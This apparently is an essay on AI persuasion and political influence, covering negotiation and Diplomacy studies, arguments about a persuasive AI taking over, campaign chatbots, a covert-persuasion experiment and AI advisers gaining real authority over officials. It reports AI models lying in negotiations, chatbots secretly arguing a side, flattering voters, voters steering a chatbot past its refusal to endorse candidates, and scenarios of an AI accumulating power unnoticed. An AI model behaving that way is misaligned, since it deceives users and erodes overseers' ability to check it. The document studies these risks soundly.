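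Competition between AI systems would help voters only if the systems had different aims and voters consulted more than one. Five chatbots built on one supplier's model might all leave out the same facts, and a person who takes every question to the same assistant hears only one side.

### Persuading people by offering them good deals

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot offer the judge anything, but persuaders outside a courtroom often have something to offer, and then the formula no longer limits them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find something truly in their interest and show them why. An AI that was extremely good at finding mutually beneficial deals would be extremely persuasive even if it never deceived anyone. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could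 become, and that this bound is probably well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system.

One example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. The Democratic leader had almost no formal authority, and the previous two leaders had both lost their seats. Johnson noticed that many senators were on committees they didn't much want, so he treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and got senators to swap. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they kept dealing with him because he got them what they wanted. An AI could do the same for far more people, and each success would give more of them a reason to tell it what they wanted.

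Binder thinks this could be dangerous even though everyone gains from their own deal. Each person might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but anyone who refuses a deal loses all its benefits and barely slows the AI down. Competing AI systems might offer people better terms, but a system with a small lead could find better deals, use the gains to get further ahead, and end up with most of the power.

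The argument depends on AI being good at finding deals, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which three players trade coloured chips that each of them values differently. Groups of people had achieved 53.7% of the possible gains, because they traded cautiously and liked swaps that looked even, such as one chip for one chip. In simulations, groups of AI agents achieved 59.5%.

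The team then gave 243 people access to this AI, which ran on a fast and fairly small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups that could let it trade for them gained 8.4 percentage points over the human baseline, though after correction for multiple comparisons this gain could be due to chance. Even players who traded for themselves in these groups did better because the AI made better offers, as Binder's theory predicts. Groups that could only take the AI's advice gained almost nothing, since people often ignored or changed its suggestions. Yet 44% of participants liked the advising version best, and only 19% preferred to hand over their turns.

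*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply contracts, also found that a buyer who uses a more capable model doesn't necessarily get a better deal, because capable models tend towards balanced deals. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) found that a neutral model that learns both sides' interests in a short conversation can help them reach better agreements, which is close to what Johnson did for senators.

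Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that their AI negotiators accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to their own advantage. The negotiators often made concessions without getting enough in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. An AI like that could be a useful go-between, but unlike Lyndon Johnson, it would be poor at using deals to gain influence.

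*Project Deal* (2026) found a different result in a real market, where 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals in the version that counted. In parallel versions, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model got $38 from the same buyer. People rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

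Better models sometimes win more for their own side, and the losers may not notice. Haggling over a used bike leaves little room for both sides to gain, which may be why the stronger model's skill got it a better price. Much of politics is more like Johnson's committee seats, where a skilled go-between can please nearly everyone and still gain power.

### Strategy in games of alliance

A strategist can win without being a good talker. The best-known evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private, make promises that aren't binding, and all move at the same time. In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an online league without telling its opponents. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero averaged 25.8% of the possible score over 40 games, compared with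 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero planned its moves before writing each message. From the board and the conversations so far, one part of the system predicted what every player would do. It then chose a move for Cicero and one for Cicero's partner that the partner might agree to. A small language model turned this plan into a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsense or revealed too much.

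Cicero could not have learned all this by playing against itself. In chess, such practice leads towards unbeatable play. In a game that requires allies, an AI that has practised only with its own copies may settle on habits that human partners find strange, and Meta's researchers had seen this happen even in Diplomacy games played without talking. They used records of real games to keep Cicero's play close to that of humans. Training an AI to get better at building coalitions poses the same difficulty, since its copies are a poor substitute for actual politicians.

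Two years later, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's talking had contributed. In 24 new games, human players wrote down their planned moves before negotiating, so the team could see when they changed plans to follow another player's suggestion. They did so for 21.1% of suggestions from other humans and 10.9% of Cicero's. Cicero broke fewer promises than the humans did, but they suspected its messages of being lies twice as often as they suspected each other's.

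Even so, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also held much more territory than people who played the same countries. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 supply centres, while humans averaged 1.0. In games between copies of Cicero, being able to send messages hardly affected the results. Cicero won mainly through better planning, and it persuaded people about half as well as they persuaded each other.

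Cicero's language model is now very old. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) showed that general-purpose models can play the game without special training, and that larger ones generally score higher. OpenAI's o3 did best, building up large armies while staying on good terms with the other players. Those players were all copies of one small model, though, so we can't tell from this result how o3 would do against people.

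Newer comparisons with humans give no single answer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Business-school negotiation exercises | The best AI agents reach the level of MBA students |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | Humans win 45.2% of games, a standard AI agent 20.0% |
| A repeated game against bots with hidden patterns | The best AI models win more often than humans |

*PieArena* (2026), the source of the first result, also measured dishonesty. Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 34%, while models from xAI lied much less. So negotiating well doesn't require a fixed amount of lying, and a supplier probably has some control over how much its models lie.

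In Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone argues about whom to vote out. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that the other players voted against the standard AI agent about eleven times as often as against a human. That agent ran on a model from 2024, so its failure may be weak evidence about current systems. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes how Gemini 3 models, which led its Werewolf rankings in January 2026, catch players whose votes contradict their words, though those players were other AI models.

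The pattern-finding game in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) bears most directly on whether there is a limit to how far AI could exceed human skill. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 beat humans at the game because they spotted the bots' habits sooner, so their advantage was speed, as with the debaters. Given enough rounds, humans won about as often, and no player, human or AI, could beat the most complicated bot.

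These tests give little evidence of how well AI can judge timing, such as when to call an election or break with an ally. Cicero modelled only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might change a relationship later in the game. Most of the other tests end within hours, while a politician may wait ten years before calling in a favour.

### Whether a small advantage would be enough

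Some people who worry about an AI takeover think the debate over how far AI could exceed human skill matters less than it seems. They argue that Lenin and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, so an AI only slightly more persuasive than they were might do the same through human allies. It could support many ambitious people at once and drop the ones who failed. Lenin got nowhere for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. The heads of AI companies might be the easiest people to win over first, since they already want to believe their systems are trustworthy.

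Small advantages add up. If a persuader has a 55% chance of winning over each of 101 legislators, and their decisions are independent, it will win a majority about 84% of the time. Real legislators follow their parties and each other, so the true figure would be lower. The advantage would disappear if the other side had an equally good AI.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because many people as ambitious as Lenin failed, and we can't tell how much of the difference was skill. An AI would also have to keep supporting its allies for years without its supplier noticing or replacing it with a newer model that had other aims, and suppliers now release new models every few months.

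In a discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one commenter wondered what disastrous thing an AI could talk a leader into that human advisers would not have suggested anyway. The commenter was more worried that events might move too fast for leaders to follow, and that they would have to rely on AI advisers whose reasoning they could no longer check. In that case, even an unpersuasive AI could decide what a government does.

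## From single conversations to public opinion and elections

An AI that can out-argue a debating champion has no effect on people who never talk to it. The number of votes it could win depends on several quantities multiplied together:

*votes won* = *N* × *r* × *s* × *d* × *k* − *u*

*N* is the number of people a campaign wants to influence. Its reach, *r*, is the share of them it engages at all, and *s* is the share of those engaged who stay for a proper conversation. One conversation has an effect *d*, *k* is the share of that effect that lasts until people vote, and *u* is whatever the opponents win back. If any of the multiplied terms is tiny, the result will be small even if the others are large.

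The experiments with debaters and canvassers mainly measured *d*. The researchers paid people to turn up and stay, which made *r* and *s* close to 1.

### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections let chatbots text voters, which produced some real figures for *r* and *s*. A campaign gives the chatbot its candidate's biography, policies and approved answers. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a human usually writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", but he used one of these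 systems because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

Few of the voters contacted replied. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News reporting that one campaign got responses from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10 to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, responded.

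Marty Santalucia of the texting firm Vector Political told NPR of a higher reply rate, 5 to 10%. But his firm sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texted most people several times.

One problem is that people dislike political texts. Stefanie Party, who lives in Cleveland, told NPR she sometimes got five a day. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubted that AI could "rescue channels that people already hate".

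### What a million texts might achieve

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and gets the response rates that Tadepalli cites. Suppose also that each conversation has an effect of 21 percentage points, which is how far one open conversation with an AI moved support for a policy in a large experiment published in November 2026.

| Step | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 1,000,000 |
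| Reply | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Stay engaged | 10–20% of those | 1,700–3,400 |
| Change sides | 21% of those | about 360–710 |

Most of the assumptions behind this estimate favor the campaign. For it to hold, the people who stay must be as easy to persuade as paid participants and must not already support the candidate. The candidate must also be as easy to promote as the policy in that experiment, which few Americans had firm views about. The Spokesman-Review reports that in the experiments with real candidates, conversations won over roughly 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland but only 1 in 25 in the United States. At 1 in 25, the campaign would gain 68 to 136 votes.

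The estimate also leaves out fading effects and opposing campaigns. About a third of the shift in the candidate experiments remained weeks later. If that much lasts until people vote, the estimated gain of 68 to 136 votes shrinks to 23 to 45. If the other side texts the same people with an equally good chatbot, the expected gain is about zero.

The estimate may understate the campaign's gains because it leaves out any effect on the 983,000 people who didn't reply, many of whom may have read the opening text. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes a small effect of this kind. If the opening text, which a campaign could send without AI, brought out one extra supporter per thousand people, it would add about 1,000 votes, more than all the conversations together.

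A few hundred votes can decide a presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But such margins are rare, and campaigns can't predict where they will occur.

Making the chatbot more persuasive would help less than getting more people to talk to it. Even a chatbot that converted everybody who stayed to talk would win only 1,700 to 3,400 votes from the campaign's million texts. Today's AI would win 210,000 if all million people talked to it.

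### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, also calls persuasion the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult one in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Generating a chatbot's words costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes on getting people to listen. By this estimate, AI cuts the cost of persuasion by only a quarter to a half.

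Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to listen and trust the source by default. He also suspects that people who volunteer for such a study don't hold their opinions very strongly. A door-to-door canvasser has none of these advantages.

If Simon and Tadepalli are right, AI should have much more influence when people are already using it for something else.

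### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was too blatant to escape notice, but a company could give its chatbot subtler instructions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski of Columbia University and Joshua Kalla of Yale tested what effect that would have.

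The researchers built their own chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Although they paid participants, only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, so they ran into the attention problem before they tried to persuade anybody.

Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The team then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

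- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people used an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used an ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up UBI only when a conversation had already turned to jobs, taxes, poverty or a similar topic. It could make its argument at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The team chose UBI because everyday conversations offer many such openings and because most Americans haven't made up their minds about it.

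Even so, UBI came up much less than the team had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The team then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to talk about, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
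| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on a yes-or-no question | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the yes-or-no question | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

For the yes-or-no question, the team counted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The estimated effect on people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

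The covert arguments were probably too short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. So *d* depends on how long people are willing to stay on the subject, and a campaign can't treat it as a fixed number to multiply by the size of its audience.

An earlier test on the same service supports this. The team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to praise its effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, too small to distinguish from zero. Covert persuasion can evidently work when people have another reason to discuss the subject.

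The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. It covered one issue, with few exposures and a restrained prompt, and the team did not train its models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

The study probably overstates the danger in other ways. The team paid people to hold ten conversations a week, steered them towards economics and chose an issue on which opinions should shift easily. Only 0.04% of conversations on the service concerned abortion, so a chatbot with covert instructions on that issue would have had almost no chances to sway users.

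A company that pushed harder would also be easier to catch. Even these brief remarks made participants slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't measurably use it less during the experiment.

But a one-point effect matters if enough people use the assistant. Among a million users it would be 10,000 people, at least 14 times what the texting campaign could expect from its million. The true effect on the yes-or-no question may be zero or as high as 3.7 points, which would be 37,000 people. A supplier with hundreds of millions of users already has the audience the texting campaign lacks, so it can influence more people even if it is much less persuasive.

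### Advertisements and the election results

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms also used AI to make advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 of these ads by May and at least 164 by early September, with spending of almost $80 million. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts total spending at $187 million, over 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Democrats mostly avoided them. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats cited the ads as evidence that Republicans can't be trusted.

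The true total is higher, because the Wesleyan researchers relied on news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI to identify the ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The researchers could easily have missed an undisclosed AI ad that looked like ordinary film.

The Republicans lost badly. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) notes that James Talarico won the Senate race in Texas even though he was one of the candidates opponents imitated most often in deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. Tadepalli adds that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about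 four points in key races.

Tadepalli may be right that the ads had little effect, but the election results are weak evidence for it because nobody assigned the ads at random. Nearly all of them came from Republicans, so anything else that hurt the party in 2026 would make the AI ads look ineffective. Parties also spend most where they are in danger of losing. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026), Republican money dominated the most competitive Senate races in the autumn. If spending on AI ads followed the same pattern, the ads would often have appeared in races that Republicans lost, even if they worked.

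Comparing the results with the polls partly solves this problem, since polls already reflect the national mood. But they also reflect any persuasion that happened before the pollsters called, and some of these ads had been running since the spring. A polling error of four points could also hide an effect of half a point in either direction.

An AI-made video is also a one-way message, while the most worrying experiments tested conversations. Simon notes that conversations in the largest British study were 41 to 52% more persuasive than static messages. Chatbot texting is closer to what those experiments measured, but it would probably have won at most several hundred votes per million people texted, too few to detect in any election result. The results would look the same whether the chatbots were bad at persuasion or very good at it but seldom got a reply.

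The results count against the most dramatic fears, because an AI that moved a tenth of the electorate towards one party would have been hard to miss. To detect smaller effects, a campaign could text a random half of its contact list and then survey both halves.

### Persuaders that people already listen to

The bottleneck argument is strongest when strangers interrupt people and weaker when people start the conversation themselves, as voters do when they ask a chatbot about an election. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week, from a study commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. Campaigns have started trying to influence the answers.

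Such questions are still a small part of AI use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

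An assistant could also earn attention by proving useful over time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI's doubts about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the AI helps limit the damage, and the politician listens the next time. In the UBI experiment, people's trust in the chatbot rose only slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Those who trusted it more seemed to change their views more, but the difference could be due to chance.

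AI companions may have even more influence, because their users return for the company itself and may talk to them about anything. The UBI experiment provides little evidence about companions, because its participants used the chatbot for things like planning trips and checking facts. Few people would feel disloyal for ignoring the views on welfare of a chatbot they use that way.

The company that runs a social media feed has the greatest reach, since it can choose what its users see without needing them to reply. Tadepalli deliberately leaves feeds out because he wants to know whether the persuasion in the experiments works in real life. That is sensible for his question, but his evidence therefore doesn't cover all of AI's possible influence on public opinion. An AI that ranks posts could decide which arguments became well known even if humans wrote all of them.

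### Fake accounts and influence operations

Fake accounts can get attention by joining discussions that people are already reading. The secret AI accounts on Reddit that Linch describes did this very well, but they were posting among people who had asked others to challenge their opinions.

Real influence operations have been much less successful. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations have used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

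OpenAI's 2024 report could cover only operations that ran on the company's own models. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects professional operators to prefer open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers without a supplier watching. He describes automated personas that could argue around the clock, keep the same character across several platforms and last from one election to the next. To his knowledge, no state agency or platform systematically identifies large operations of this kind.

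If so, investigators may be catching mainly the clumsy operators, and the lack of known successes is weaker evidence than it seems. But an operation that changed many minds would need a large real audience, which is difficult to hide. Olejnik also expects everyone involved in elections to use such tools soon. Much of their effect would then cancel out, though not in a contest where one side had far more accounts or better models.

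Fake accounts might also influence readers without winning any arguments. If a hundred accounts appear to share an opinion, readers may conclude that it is more common or more respectable than they had thought. Experiments with a single chat partner can't measure this effect.

### Whether labels protect people

NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant. Knowing this may not make people harder to persuade.

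*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or can't change them, so participants probably saw little point in arguing.

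People care more about whom to vote for than about when to exercise, so the effect may not carry over to politics. But participants in the candidate experiments also knew they were talking to an AI, and they still changed their views.

Labels seem to matter more for video. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which the foundation of an association of political consultants added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video significantly more when it had a disclaimer. This makes sense because a video is supposed to show that something happened, and a label casts doubt on that, whereas a statistic about hospital waiting times is just as true or false whoever typed it. However, a false label could discredit genuine footage.

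Labeling a chatbot as AI may even increase its reach. A representative of Convos, which sells AI texting, told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more inclined to reply when they know they are texting with an AI (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*). This is only a vendor's anecdote, but if it is true, a labeling rule meant to protect voters could lead more of them to talk with campaigns' chatbots.

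Telling people whose side the AI is on may be more useful. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison that found AI models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. They also cite one by Orchinik and Rand that found a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. Stefanie Party's complaint to NPR was more about who is behind an AI than about the AI itself. Even if an AI seemed to be giving her good information, she said, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

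## How advice to voters and officials can become control

A campaign has to find voters and get them to listen, but people can go to an AI adviser on their own. If its answers keep turning out well, people may stop checking them. The adviser then decides questions that the law still leaves to a voter, a minister or a parliament, and it may never have to argue for its answers.

### How an adviser can decide without formal power

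Weber noticed that an expert official could have more real power than his minister. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when this happens. In their model, an overseer has the right to decide and an adviser can only make suggestions. The possible projects look alike at first, and at least one would be a disaster. Both people investigate. The overseer has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability *e*.

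If the overseer's investigation succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser wants. If only the adviser's succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If both fail, nothing happens. The adviser therefore decides in this share of cases:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose an AI adviser's investigations succeed 90% of the time. The table compares a minister who masters 60% of her decisions herself with one who masters 5%.

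| | Minister masters 60% | Minister masters 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Minister decides | 60% | 5% |
| Adviser decides | 36% | 85.5% |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 4% | 9.5% |

Both ministers have the same legal powers. The second could overrule the AI at any time, but in about 86 out of 100 cases she would not know what to do instead.

The result depends on her finding it worthwhile to follow advice she hasn't checked. Let *B* be the value of her favourite project, and *α* the average fraction of *B* she gets from the adviser's favourite. If *α* is above zero, she does better by approving his proposal than by doing nothing, while choosing blindly risks the disaster. So she doesn't have to trust him much. She will still approve his proposals if they give her a tenth of *B* on average, though she should refuse if his favourites would harm her on average.

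Aghion and Tirole mention an exception. If she knows that one of the options he might propose would hurt her, but not which, she can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't that one. This works only if he can give her evidence she can check.

### Why better advisers get less checking

If the minister's own investigation succeeds, she gets *B*. If it fails, she relies on the adviser, who has something to propose with probability *e*, so she gets *αeB* on average. A successful investigation therefore gains her the difference, (1 − *αe*)*B*. The more often the adviser has something to propose, and the more his aims match hers, the less she gains by investigating.

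Suppose, for example, that *α* is 0.8 and that the effort of checking rises steadily, so that it is worth her while to master a share 1 − *αe* of decisions. With an adviser who succeeds half the time, she masters 60% and he decides 20%. If an AI that succeeds 90% of the time replaces him, she masters only 28% and the AI decides 65%. If she had kept checking as much as before, the AI would have decided 36%. More than half of the increase in the adviser's control therefore comes from her checking less.

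Handing over control raises her average result from 0.58 to 0.76 of *B*, after subtracting the cost of checking. Because this makes her better off, a warning against it may not persuade her.

If she is wrong about the AI's aims, and its proposals give her 0.3 of what she could have had instead of 0.8, her result falls to about 0.44 of *B*, which is worse than with the less able human. She could discover this by checking, but she now checks much less.

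Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift control to a subordinate, and these are fairly typical of a government department. An overseer with too many subordinates can't study each one's proposals, and an urgent decision leaves time for only a quick look. When several overseers share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave the checking to the others.

One part of their model doesn't carry over to AI. They saw a benefit in the overseer's loss of control, because a human subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. An AI will presumably work just as hard however often its proposals are rejected. A government could therefore check an AI more closely than it checks its officials without getting worse advice, though it may lack the time or knowledge to do so.

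### How many voters ask chatbots

A voter has formal authority over her ballot, but she may know almost nothing about most of the contests on it. Even so, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October found that only 8% were using chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, although about half used chatbots for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

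*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) breaks these users down by purpose. About three-quarters had looked for candidates' positions, and 71% had checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

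Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The October figure is lower, but it covers all adults and comes from a question about elections only.

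These surveys miss people who get AI answers without opening a chatbot. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above their search results. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 13% of adults use chatbots to get news, and news affects votes whether or not it mentions an election.

### Recommendations of candidates

AI companies train their chatbots to avoid endorsing candidates, but voters get around this easily. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude who to vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for Karen Bass for mayor instead of Nithya Raman. In Georgia, Chris Johnson got ChatGPT to name the most libertarian candidate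 by telling it to go by the candidates' voting history. He said he felt a bit lazy for not doing more.

Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent about an hour on his ballot with Claude's help, compared with perhaps 20 hours the previous time, and checked some of the links. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, had an AI compare school board candidates with his values, then checked his choices with friends who knew local politics better. His friends were an independent check of the kind that *E* measures.

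These voters supplied the values and asked the AI to find the match. If it does so faithfully, they lose nothing by relying on it and may even gain, since hardly anyone would have spent an evening reading about candidates for county office. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the eight-week experiment, told the paper that we have to ask what voters would otherwise do.

But the match may be less faithful than it looks. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the researcher Rafael Batista warns that a chatbot may pick out information that supports the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Adam Johnson, who spent hours going through his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT, called it "kind of a people pleaser".

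Flattery of this sort gives the chatbot little control over a race in which the voter already has a favourite, but the chatbot has much more control when she has none. Several of the voters NPR interviewed used chatbots for such races, which were minor ones with little news coverage. The answer then depends heavily on what the chatbot can find, and Velez expects this to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have started publishing more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points, so some of the influence over voters goes to the people who write the chatbot's sources.

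### How accurate the answers are

Audits of chatbots' election answers have produced widely different results, largely because they tested different things. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI practical questions, such as how to register and who was running. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error, but by early 2026 none did.

The firm Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Registration deadlines are easier to get right than a developing news story. A test that also counts poorly chosen sources as failures will record many more failures than one that counts only factual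 errors.

Chatbots also handle propaganda fairly well. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

Omissions may matter more than errors, because a voter can look up a claim that seems wrong but has no cue to look for a candidate who was left out. States United found that ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Most of these omissions involved Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting filings. Only 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the state's official election website, so most didn't tell voters where to find a complete list.

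OpenAI has since dealt with part of this. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) says ChatGPT now gives voting information compiled with election officials and links to official sources. The company also tests its models for political bias and aims for neutral answers by default. Yet just before the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) still reported that chatbots recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong.

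An outsider can't easily check such advice for bias, because different people get different answers. Researchers at MIT are collecting examples, but Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they think it is too early to draw firm conclusions.

### What asking a chatbot does to voters

Experiments on chatbots that only answer questions have had mixed results. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that talking to an AI improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. They also found that about 13% of eligible British voters had used AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

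Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with three AI models. Although nobody had instructed the models to persuade, Joe Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points because the models leaned towards the Democrats.

If the 3% of adults who wanted help choosing in 2026 had all shifted that far, and had voted at the same rate as everyone else, the national margin would have moved by about an eighth of a point. The models in that experiment are now old, and suppliers have since worked on making their models more neutral. But the effect would grow as more people asked for help, and if the leading chatbots all leaned the same way, their effects would not cancel out the way those of rival campaigns do.

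### Officials who use AI

Officials decide more than voters do, and they have more help checking the advice they get. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether he should think the opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained records showing that Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

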